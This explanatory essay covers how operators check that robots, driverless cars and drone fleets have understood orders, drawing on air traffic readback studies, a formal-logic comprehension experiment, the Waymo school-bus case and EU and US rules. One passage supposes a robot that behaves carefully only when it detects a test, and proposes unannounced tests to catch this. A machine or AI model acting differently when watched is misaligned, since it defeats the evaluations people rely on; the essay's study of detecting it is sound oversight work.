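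A robot that bases its decisions on the preferences that best explain its orders so far should nearly always obey the first one, because the simplest explanation of a single order is that the person wants it done. If the robot is inclined to disobey its first order, its model of those preferences is probably missing something, and it can respond by becoming more obedient. An operator can look for the same warning sign when a new robot arrives.

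If a robot is designed to follow every order, the operator can verify it by comparing its actions with the order, and any difference is a fault. Verification is harder if the robot may depart from orders, because a difference could be a fault or good judgement. A match is also weaker evidence that the robot adopted the order, since it might have done the same thing anyway. The operator therefore has to test it with a harmless order to do something it wouldn't have chosen, such as a pointless detour through an empty hall.

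The operator's job would be easier if the robot had to announce any departure from its orders before it moved and wait for an answer. In the example above, a one-line question would settle whether the order was a mistake and give the operator a chance to mention the pipe. An order to stop is different because waiting for an answer could cause the harm the operator is trying to prevent. A robot could be allowed to question its route but still have to obey every order to stop.

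### What a short test leaves out

With a black-box robot, the tester can only set up situations and watch what the robot does. Brown and colleagues show that no such test can establish exact alignment. A robot that chooses well in every tested situation may still choose badly in another. If its behaviour is partly random, it may also choose differently the next time it meets the same situation. A robot that makes a serious mistake in 1 of every 200 situations still has a 78% chance of passing a test of 50 situations picked at random (0.995^50 ≈ 0.78).

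Choosing the test situations carefully helps. One of Brown and colleagues' methods picks situations in which the best action is much better than the average one, so the test concentrates on serious mistakes. Many of these situations turned out to be important for the same reason, so they lengthened the test without adding much information. Another method picks situations along routes that reveal as much as possible about the person's preferences. It needed fewer questions and was nearly always right in simple simulated worlds. Both methods require the tester to know which features matter, so neither would cover something the tester hadn't anticipated, such as a burst pipe.

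Brown and colleagues prove that, in theory, two specially built environments are enough to check a rational robot across an infinite family of others. But the tester would have to be able to build any environment and find out what the robot would do in every situation in the two test environments. That isn't possible for someone testing a delivery robot in a corridor for an afternoon.

Longer tests don't help if the machine behaves differently whenever it detects one. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised a laboratory emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test, so more laboratory tests would have produced more good results. A robot could develop a similar difference without anyone intending it, for example if its training in careful behaviour took place mainly in tidy rooms with an engineer nearby. In Brown and colleagues' terms, the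 engineer and the tidy room are part of the situation, so passing a test there doesn't show how the robot will behave in the same corridor at visiting time.

An operator can look for such a difference by mixing unannounced test orders into ordinary work, with the usual staff and clutter, and comparing the results with those of announced tests. Suppose the robot avoids the crowd in all 50 announced tests but in only 41 of 50 unannounced ones. If the announcement made no difference, all nine failures would fall among the unannounced tests in only about one in 760 comparisons. Equal results would be less informative, because the robot might have recognised both sets as tests.

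## How reliable are the people who check?

A readback, a displayed plan or a formula helps only if the person checking it notices when it is wrong. Some of the best evidence on how often people notice comes from air traffic control, where researchers can replay recordings of real traffic and count the mistakes.

### What air traffic controllers miss

Under international rules, pilots must repeat the safety-related parts of a controller's instruction, such as a new altitude or heading, and the controller must correct any mistake. A wrong repetition is a readback error, and a controller who fails to correct it makes a hearback error. In AVweb's *Hear Back, Read Back*, a US controller admits that busy controllers are often tempted to move on while the pilot is still talking.

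*An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) counted both kinds of error for aircraft cruising between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) did the same for control towers, and *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) did so for the airspace around airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined cruising aircraft again, using recordings from June 2016.

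| Recordings | Instructions | Readback errors | Errors the controller missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruising aircraft, 1993 study | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Towers, 1994 study | 8,444 | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Arrivals and departures, 1996 study | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| Cruising aircraft, 2017 study | 1,169 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

Controllers missed 44 of the 136 errors, about a third, so roughly one instruction in 500 ended with an uncorrected mistake. They did better with cruising aircraft. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding* (Helmke, Ondřej and colleagues) suggests that controllers miss more errors when they handle more transmissions in the same time.

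Some European figures are worse. Jameel and Helmke (2023), in *Lessons Learned from the Speech Recognition and Understanding project HAAWAII*, put the readback error rate at 1–4% and report that controllers miss 40–60% of these errors. SESAR, a European air traffic research programme, reports 87 errors in about 2,000 exchanges, or roughly 4%. Part of the gap may come from what each team counted as an error.

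Controllers notice some mistakes more reliably than others. In the 1996 recordings they missed 16 of 29 wrong headings but only 3 of 14 wrong altitudes, perhaps because they assign the same altitudes routinely and an odd one stands out. One controller told a pilot to fly heading 310 and reduce speed to 210. The pilot read back heading 210 and speed 310, and the controller didn't notice the swap. Pilots are also more likely to make errors when reading back long instructions. In the 1993 recordings, instructions with five or more pieces of information were 4% of the total but accounted for 26% of readback errors.

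Each side can also rely too much on the other. Cardosi and colleagues note that some pilots who are unsure of an instruction read back what they think they heard and hope the controller will correct any mistake. If the controller misses the mistake and says nothing, the pilot can take the silence as confirmation.

The counts leave out several kinds of failure. In the 1996 recordings, pilots gave a full readback to only 60% of instructions, so controllers had no chance to hear some misunderstandings. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that this share had risen to more than 82% by 2004. The counts also omit cases in which the controller gives the wrong instruction and the pilot repeats it correctly, because the two match. They also omit mistakes made after a correct readback, such as when one pilot read back the right radio frequency and then dialled in the wrong one.

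Readbacks work well in aviation partly because pilots rarely make mistakes. LIMP got the sequence of subgoals wrong in 20 of 150 cases, so if an operator missed a third of those, about one order in 23 would go ahead with an unnoticed error. An operator at home or in a warehouse also has less training than an air traffic controller and no standard phrases to listen for.

### Judging what a formula allows

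In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can tell if a set of formal rules will keep robots out of trouble. The rules were written in signal temporal logic, which can include time limits and numerical thresholds. The 62 participants were mostly members of the public, but 13 were familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems.

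Each participant first practised with feedback and then judged 30 cases from a set of 60. A case showed a game of capture the flag on a grid, together with the rules that the blue team's robots had to obey. To win, blue had to fetch the flag and bring it home without running into red robots, which never moved. Participants chose one of three answers:

- Every plan that obeys the rules wins.
- No plan can obey the rules.
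- Some plan obeys the rules and loses.

The rules appeared as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. On average, participants got 13.6 of the 30 cases right, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half the cases in the set were valid, so a person who answered "valid" every time would have averaged about 50%.

The format made no significant difference, although participants tended to prefer the English text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole explanation, because people also have to work out everything that a set of rules permits. Participants judged valid rules correctly more often than not, but they were usually wrong about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants looked for one winning plan and approved the rules once they had found it. A reader who did this with the hospital robot's formula would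 approve it without noticing the route that passes through the ward first.

Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly (its correlation with the score was 0.28), and scores varied a good deal among people who had it. These people were also very confident, and were no less confident when they were wrong. An operator therefore can't rely on an expert's confidence to judge whether the expert was right to approve a formula.

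The participants were new to the task and risked only a smaller payment if they made a mistake, so real operators might do better. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues, who had asked students and researchers whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants had training and scored higher, but their task was easier and they had only two answers to choose from. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) followed up the capture-the-flag study with *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*.

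Until these experiments, developers had mostly assumed that people could read formulas. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called formal specifications interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

### When saying yes becomes a habit

Participants in the capture-the-flag study leaned towards approval even though half of the rules were faulty. An operator whose robot is right 99 times in 100 has much less reason to check carefully. People can miss omissions even in their own instructions, as users of the Distill tool did.

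Frequent requests probably make this worse. Helmke and colleagues predict, without having measured it, that controllers will most likely start to ignore an automatic alarm that is often false. A robot's needless questions could plausibly have the same effect on its operator.

An operator who approves requests without checking them is hard to detect from a short record. Suppose a careful operator receives 200 requests a day, 1% of them wrong, and catches two thirds of the wrong ones. On about a quarter of days (0.9933^200 ≈ 0.26), this operator will reject nothing, and the day's record will look the same as that of someone who approves everything. The chance of no rejections over ten working days is almost zero, so a supervisor would learn more from two weeks of records. Response times may reveal the problem sooner, because someone who approves a ten-line plan in one second hasn't read it.

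### The school bus in Austin

A person can also give the wrong answer to a sensible question from a machine. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes such a case in Austin, Texas. At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, in clear weather, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out.

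An empty driverless Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop as it approached a school bus from the opposite direction on a road with no central divider. Three other cars then passed the bus in the next lane. The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to remote assistance, a service in which a distant person advises a car that continues to drive itself. Another car passed the bus before an assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, and none hit anyone.

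NTSB's account doesn't specify what the Waymo car's sensors had detected. The car had stopped without help, and its question mentioned both the bus and its signals, so its software had at least identified the right explanation as a possibility. The software may have detected the flashing lights and requested confirmation, or it may not have established that the vehicle was a school bus. Video shows that the signals were active, but the footage may have come from the bus's own cameras, so it doesn't show what the car detected. NTSB also doesn't explain what the assistant could see, or for how long.

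The car's software may have been at fault as well as the wrong answer. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Waymo had recalled its cars in December to update their software, after finding a fault that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving on. Investigators could replay the January scene in a simulator with the answer "Yes" to see whether the car would have waited.

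The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined a probable cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### Should a machine accept an answer that contradicts its sensors?

An answer from a person is evidence, and a machine can weigh it against its own. Suppose a car is 90% sure that a bus has active signals, and its assistants answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

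(0.90 × 0.05) / (0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.32.

After the "No", children are probably not boarding, but there is still nearly a one in three chance that they are. If the car had been 99% sure beforehand that they were, the chance would still be 84%. These figures assume that the car's percentages are accurate, which somebody would have to check against past cases.

A car that mistakenly waits for a parked bus delays some traffic, but one that passes a bus that is loading may hit a child. The car could therefore act at once on an assistant's answer that makes it more cautious, but ask a second assistant before following one that makes it less cautious. The second answer adds little if both assistants see the same blurred picture.

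Aviation has a rule for one such conflict. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that can order the crew to climb or descend. Under EASA's *AMC and GM to SERA*, guidance from the European aviation regulator, a crew that receives a contrary instruction from a controller follows the system and tells the controller why by reporting "Unable, TCAS RA". But the rule makes sense only because the system does its one narrow job reliably.

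A machine that never gives way to a person can be dangerous too. According to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*, hundreds of Waymo cars stalled in intersections during a blackout in San Francisco and blocked emergency vehicles. In Austin, a police officer had to leave the scene of a mass shooting to move a stalled Waymo by hand. People need a way to override a machine in such cases, but a one-word reply to a routine question probably shouldn't be enough to do it.

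### One person, many machines

A remote assistant may serve many vehicles, so a question can arrive while the assistant is busy with another. Suppose each robot works for 30 minutes on average between questions, and each answer takes about a minute. If the questions come at random, a standard queueing model gives these results:

| Robots per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before the operator starts on a question |
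|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 23 seconds |
| 20 | 62% | 1 minute 16 seconds |
| 30 | 87% | 3 minutes 35 seconds |

Tripling the number of robots makes the average wait more than nine times as long, and an operator who can see the queue has a reason to hurry. Questions also tend to arrive together. Lennertz and colleagues found that controllers and pilots used the radio 35% of the time on average, but up to 64% in the busiest hour. The radio was busiest during dense traffic and bad weather, when pilots are most likely to need help. If a blackout makes 30 robots send questions at once, the last one waits about half an hour.

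With several machines, an order or answer can also go to the wrong one. In 79 cases in the 1996 recordings, pilots replied under a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and 53% of these discrepancies went uncorrected. One controller gave flight 51 a speed restriction meant for flight 1751 of the same airline. The pilot of flight 51 asked whether the instruction was for that flight, and the controller then repeated it to flight 1751. A robot that received another robot's order might not question it. An operator's screen can reduce the risk by showing the robot's name and camera picture beside each question.

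Outsiders know little about how driverless car companies handle these problems. School Bus Fleet reports that US Senator Edward Markey wrote to Waymo, Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla and Zoox about their use of remote assistance, and published the results in 2026. All seven refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Without that number, outsiders cannot estimate how many wrong answers the cars receive. If a company's assistants answered 10,000 questions a day and were right 99.9% of the time, they would give ten wrong answers daily.

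Markey also found that the communication delay between vehicles and assistants varied widely, and that each company set its own limit for an unsafe delay. Only Waymo used assistants overseas, and a substantial share of its assistants had no US driving licence. But the assistant in the January case was in Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain that answer. Markey has asked the road safety regulator to investigate and is working on legislation.

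### Which remedies have researchers tested?

Helmke and colleagues built a program to provide a second check on readbacks. It converts both sides of a radio exchange to text, extracts the commands and compares them. It can recognise that "one eighteen seven" and "one one eight decimal seven zero zero" are the same frequency. On real recordings from Icelandic airspace, it found 81% of readback errors. In trials with six controllers, who made difficult errors on purpose, it found 80%, and 11% of its alarms were false.

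If the controllers and the program missed errors independently, the share of errors that both missed would fall from about a third to about 6%. The real gain would probably be smaller, because a noisy transmission is hard for both. A larger share of the program's alarms would also be false in ordinary traffic, where errors are rare. If half of the readbacks in the trials were wrong, the program gave a false alarm for about 10% of the correct ones. At that rate, if only 1% of readbacks are wrong, about 92% of its alarms will be false, and controllers may stop listening to them.

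Language models may do better on unusual wording. In an example from *SCOPE* (2026), a pilot repeated "heading 330" as "30". Another component of the system accepted the readback, but the language model rejected it.

Another remedy is to ask people for information instead of approval. Siu and colleagues propose showing several sets of rules and asking which one is valid, so people can't just answer "yes". They also suggest showing examples of what the robot would do under each set, but they tested neither idea. In Austin, the car could have asked the assistant to mark the stop arm in the picture, or to choose between "out", "folded" and "can't see". The experiments on questions about ambiguous objects compared different things to ask about, so they don't show how much asking for information instead of approval would help by itself.

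Supervisors can also plant errors and count how many the operator catches. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans. A supervisor could occasionally show the operator a plan with the wrong object, as long as the robot can't carry out the plan if the operator approves it. If the operator catches 34 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is about 68%, give or take 13 percentage points. Planted errors would measure attention, but they may not improve it much. The capture-the-flag participants saw faulty rules constantly and still approved too many.

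A display of what has changed since the last order would give the operator less to read. The 1996 recordings give this idea some indirect support, if controllers noticed wrong altitudes more often because they knew the usual ones. But people who attend only to what usually changes can miss a change elsewhere. Cardosi and colleagues cite cases in which pilots' altimeters were wrong by 1,000 feet because the pilots had checked only the last two digits of the pressure setting, which are the same in 28.92 and 29.92. A display of changes would also not have shown the wrong fence setting in Orlando, which was an old value that nobody had updated. The display should therefore show whole values and compare them with the approved plan as well as the last order.

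## What should be checked before a machine acts in public?

A warehouse operator can keep people out of a robot's aisle, train the staff who work near it and show them the stop button. A shopper at a market hasn't agreed to any risk or had any training. Shoppers don't know what order the robot is following, so they can't tell a planned turn from a mistake, or a robot that has finished from one that is about to move. They may also stand where the person who wrote the order assumed nobody would.

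The number of people the robot will pass also matters. Suppose one person in 1,000 steps in front of it without looking. If the robot passes five people each morning in a warehouse, this happens about once in 200 mornings. If it passes 2,000 people each morning in a market, it happens about twice a morning, and the operator has to plan for it as an ordinary event.

### When the order itself is dangerous

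A Unitree G1, a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall, spun round and kicked a child in the stomach at a public demonstration in Xinjiang, China. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 5 June 2026) reports that the child was not seriously injured. The article is mostly joking commentary on a viral video. Its subheading attributes to unnamed engineers the claim that the robot was functioning "as intended", but the article cites no investigation. The kick may have been part of a loaded routine, a response to someone at the controls, or a fault.

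If the robot's action was part of a routine, the order could have passed every check, and the robot could have had the right file and performed it exactly. But the routine was safe only if the space around the robot was empty, and the child was inside that space.

Whoever ordered the kick presumably didn't want it to hit anyone, but a robot that plays a loaded script has no interpretation of the order that anyone could correct. The operator has to protect people another way, for example with a barrier or a sensor that blocks the kick when someone is near.

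The barrier may need to be further away than people expect. Suppose the robot's foot reaches 0.8 metres, the robot can drift 0.5 metres during the routine, and a child runs at 1.5 metres per second. If one second passes between the last look around and the end of the kick, the child can cover 1.5 metres. The clear space then needs a radius of 0.8 + 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.8 metres, so a rope one metre from the robot would be too close.

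### Seven checks before release

The accidents and experiments suggest the following sequence for releasing a machine among the public:

1. Confirm that every machine has the approved version of the order, the map and the software. The later checks apply only to machines that have that version.
2. Compare the machine's interpretation with what the operator meant, because a perfect copy of an order can still be a copy of the wrong one.
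3. Compare the order with the actual site, at the time of day when the machine will be there. The operator and the machine may agree with each other because both are relying on the same outdated map.
4. Rehearse in simulation, then in an empty area. Simulation allows tests that would be too dangerous with real people, and the empty run can reveal what the simulation left out.
5. Set limits on speed, force and area that apply whatever the order contains. They reduce the harm from mistakes that the other checks miss.
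6. Name the person who can stop the machine, and agree how. In an emergency, two people may each wait for the other to act.
7. Start with a small action that the machine can reverse. The operator then gets some evidence that the machine has adopted the order while a mistake is still easy to undo.

A correction at any point creates a new order, so the operator has to start again from the first check. Starting again is hardest to insist on just before a deadline, when a crew has finally fixed a problem and the audience is waiting.

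### A new route through a market

Suppose a delivery robot 60 centimetres wide normally takes parcels to a pharmacy along a street that is now closed for roadworks. Its operator gives it a new order: "Go through the market to the pharmacy, and keep out of the fish lane."

The operator first compares the order, map and software on the robot with the approved versions. A second robot will use the same route in the other direction, so the operator checks that one as well. On both robots, the fish lane has to be active as a no-entry zone, not just stored in memory.

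The robot displays its route on a map, with the banned fish lane shaded. The operator can check whether the shading affects the plan by removing the ban and requesting a new route. If the fish lane is a shortcut, the new route should go through it. The operator then restores the ban and marks the main aisle as blocked. The robot should find another way or report that there isn't one. If it plans a route through the fish lane, it has treated the ban as a preference.

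Next, somebody walks the route at 11 a.m. on a market day. The map was made on a Monday, when the square was empty, but today the stalls leave an aisle 1.8 metres wide. A robot that drives down the middle leaves 0.6 metres on each side, too little for a wheelchair. If it keeps to one side, it leaves 1.2 metres, which is enough. Two robots side by side would leave only 0.6 metres, so fleet control has to let them through one at a time. The fish stalls have also moved since last week, so the no-entry zone covers the wrong lane. The operator and the robot had interpreted the orders the same way, but both relied on incorrect information about the market.

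After correcting the zone and repeating the earlier checks, the operator simulates a child running out from behind each stall in turn. The robot then drives the real route at six in the morning, when nobody is there to get hurt if a drain cover catches a wheel. A run through an empty market can't show whether shoppers will step aside or crowd round the robot. The radio link may also get worse when the market fills up, because people's bodies absorb some of the signal. Somebody could test this by carrying the robot's radio through the market at a busy time.

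The speed limit depends on how far the robot travels before it stops. If it moves at speed *v*, takes time *t* to react and brakes at rate *a*, that distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a).

Suppose the robot's reaction time *t* is 0.5 seconds and its braking deceleration *a* is 1.5 metres per second squared. At 1.5 metres per second, it needs 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 metres to stop. At 0.5 metres per second, it needs about 0.33 metres. If a child steps out one metre ahead, the robot hits the child at the higher speed but stops in time at the lower one. The lower speed makes a 200-metre walk through the market take 6 minutes 40 seconds instead of 2 minutes 13 seconds. The speed limit belongs in a part of the control system that orders can't change, and the operator can test it by ordering the robot to exceed it in an empty yard.

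An attendant will walk behind the robot with a wireless stop button, and a supervisor will watch from the depot. They agree that either may stop the robot without asking, but that the attendant has the main duty to do so. They also agree that only the attendant may restart it, after looking around it. The attendant can also refuse to start. The Orlando pilot's remark about pushing back for a few more minutes suggests that this authority needs to be explicit.

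The first action should be small, but it must show which order the robot is following. The old and new routes share their first 80 metres, so the robot could drive that stretch correctly under the old order. The first useful evidence comes at the corner where the new route turns left. The attendant lets the robot turn, go five metres into the market without a parcel, stop and back out. The robot then makes an accompanied trip at a quiet hour before making one through the crowd.

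Even then the approval can go out of date within minutes, for instance if a stallholder puts out another table, so the robot needs a rule based on what it measures. If the robot is 0.6 metres wide and a wheelchair needs about 0.9, the robot should turn back when the free width falls below 1.5 metres.

### Why stopping is not always safe

Stopping in the aisle protects a child in front of the robot, but if the robot stays there, it may block a wheelchair or a fire exit. The operator could mark waiting bays every 50 metres along the route, so that the robot is never more than 25 metres from one, or 50 seconds at its market speed. The robot would stop at once for a person, then go to a bay when the way was clear. It would also go to the nearest bay if it lost its radio link.

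This robot's safe state is waiting in a bay. A safe state is one that a machine can reach from wherever it is and stay in without creating a new danger. The operator has to identify and test this state before release, because there may be no time to work one out later.

A humanoid may not have one while it is standing up. An arm bolted to a factory floor usually has brakes that hold its joints when the power goes off. A standing humanoid keeps its balance through constant small corrections by its motors, so without power it may fall. Suppose the G1 falls like a uniform rod 1.3 metres tall. Its top would reach the floor at

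√(3gh) = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.3) ≈ 6.2 metres per second,

about as fast as an object dropped from nearly 2 metres. Prada, citing the website Futurism, gives the robot's weight as roughly 70 pounds (32 kilograms). Anyone standing within about 1.3 metres could be hurt.

The robot could instead crouch under control and then switch off its motors. That is better for a child standing next to it, but worse for someone whose fingers are in a joint as the legs fold. The operator and the person holding the stop button both need to know which of these the button does.

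EU law leaves room for a controlled crouch. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), which covers machinery, requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks" and, where necessary, to trigger or allow protective movements. A machine needs no emergency stop device if the device wouldn't reduce the risk. A separate type of stop may leave the motors powered, but the machine must then monitor and maintain the stopped condition.

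A robot lying on the floor isn't necessarily in a safe state. Pulse Nigeria's *Robot runs wild after remote failure at Beijing World Robot Conference* (2026) describes a video from August in which a humanoid lay on the exhibition floor, repeatedly moving its arms and legs while staff tried to intervene. The robot had reportedly lost its connection to the remote controller, but the article relies on the video and unnamed reports, so the cause is unconfirmed. The robot's software may still have been trying to correct its balance with movements that only work when it is upright.

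Whatever happened in Beijing, an operator can test for this kind of failure by cutting the connection while the robot is standing, while it is walking and after it has fallen. Even after 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could be as high as 14%, so the operator still needs to keep the public at a distance.

For a fleet of drones, "stop" could mean hover, land or fly home. Hovering drains the batteries and doesn't move the drones away from whatever is below. If they all descend vertically, the upper ones may land on the lower ones. If they all fly home at once, their paths may cross. The pilot in Orlando let the show continue for reasons like these.

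A drone show designer can prepare escape plans in advance. A ten-minute show with a plan for every five seconds needs 120 plans. With 500 drones, each plan involves 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs that mustn't collide. A crew can't do these checks during the show, but a computer can do them beforehand. Each plan starts from the drones' intended positions, so it may fail when the fleet is out of position.

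The safest time to discover that a drone fleet is out of position is just after take-off. Before forming the first picture of the show, the drones could rise two metres and hold there while the ground station compares their positions with the plan. No drone would be above another yet, so each could land where it started if the positions were wrong.

### What the rules require

Most of the rules limit the harm that a machine can do. Few require evidence that it has understood a particular order.

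In the United States, small drones normally fly under federal rules called Part 107. Before a flight, the pilot must assess where people are, brief everyone involved on emergency procedures, and make sure the control links work. A working link doesn't prove that a drone has the right flight path. Part 107 normally allows a pilot to fly only one drone at a time, so a light show needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration. Each operator must follow the conditions in its own waiver, so the checks can differ between companies.

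The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers the military's armed systems. It requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, for instance one that clearly shows which actions they need to perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating its functions. These requirements do not include having the system restate a new order.

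The directive's testing rules come closer to the question of understanding. Tests must give sufficient confidence that a weapon will complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it can't, the weapon must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. For autonomous weapons that need approval from senior officials, a substantial change in the intended missions or surroundings can require a new approval. These rules apply to the system in general, so meeting them doesn't show that it has correctly understood a particular order. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, such as a drone that only carries supplies.

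That text may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, followed by annual reviews. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, so the deadline was 3 September. No new version had appeared by the end of September, according to RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*, a Russian-language summary of a *Washington Post* article. According to the same summary, a draft United Nations text on autonomous weapons included a provision under which a person would check targets selected by AI before a strike, but American and Russian diplomats had it removed.

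Factories have their own robot safety standard, ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in 2025. Where people share a space with a robot, it provides for limits on speed, distance and contact force. These limits can protect a worker from a robot that has misread its order, but they don't reveal the mistake. The standard is also for industrial sites, where an employer can control who comes in. ISO is drafting another standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively and can become a hazard when their power is cut. Its requirements may still change.

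The EU machinery regulation has the most explicit rule about showing an operator what a machine will do. Designers of some autonomous machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" must, where relevant, make the machine communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, including "what it is going to do and why". The regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. It excludes aircraft, military machines and most road vehicles, but will probably cover humanoids and pavement delivery robots.

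This is close to a requirement for a readback, but it appears in a list of ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It doesn't require anyone to approve the plan or compare it with the order. It also covers only operators, whom the regulation defines as people who install, run, maintain or move the machine. A shopper in the robot's path is an "exposed person". The machine must respond to people appropriately, but it doesn't have to explain its plans to the shopper.

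Several other requirements bear on the release of a new order:

| EU requirement | What it can do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| If one control can start several different actions, the machine must display the chosen action and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. | Give evidence of the interpretation | Whether a spoken order counts as such a control |
| The machine must be able to identify its installed safety software at all times. | Help the operator compare versions | Whether the order is the right one |
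| An autonomous machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space. | Limit harm | A wrong order within that space |
| The operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone at the start, or the machine must prevent the start or give a warning. | Limit harm | Someone who walks up later |
| A lost connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. | Limit harm | Which safe state to use |

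The regulation also requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands lengthy concentration. This should discourage manufacturers from relying on an attendant to watch a robot for hours and react within a second.

These duties fall mainly on the manufacturer, but the person giving the order may have only hired the robot for an afternoon. EU countries can add rules to protect people while a machine is in use. At trade fairs and demonstrations, exhibitors may show a machine that doesn't yet comply, as long as a visible sign makes this clear. The regulation requires "adequate measures" to protect people during demonstrations but doesn't specify any, so someone at the event has to work out how far the robot can kick and keep the audience farther away.
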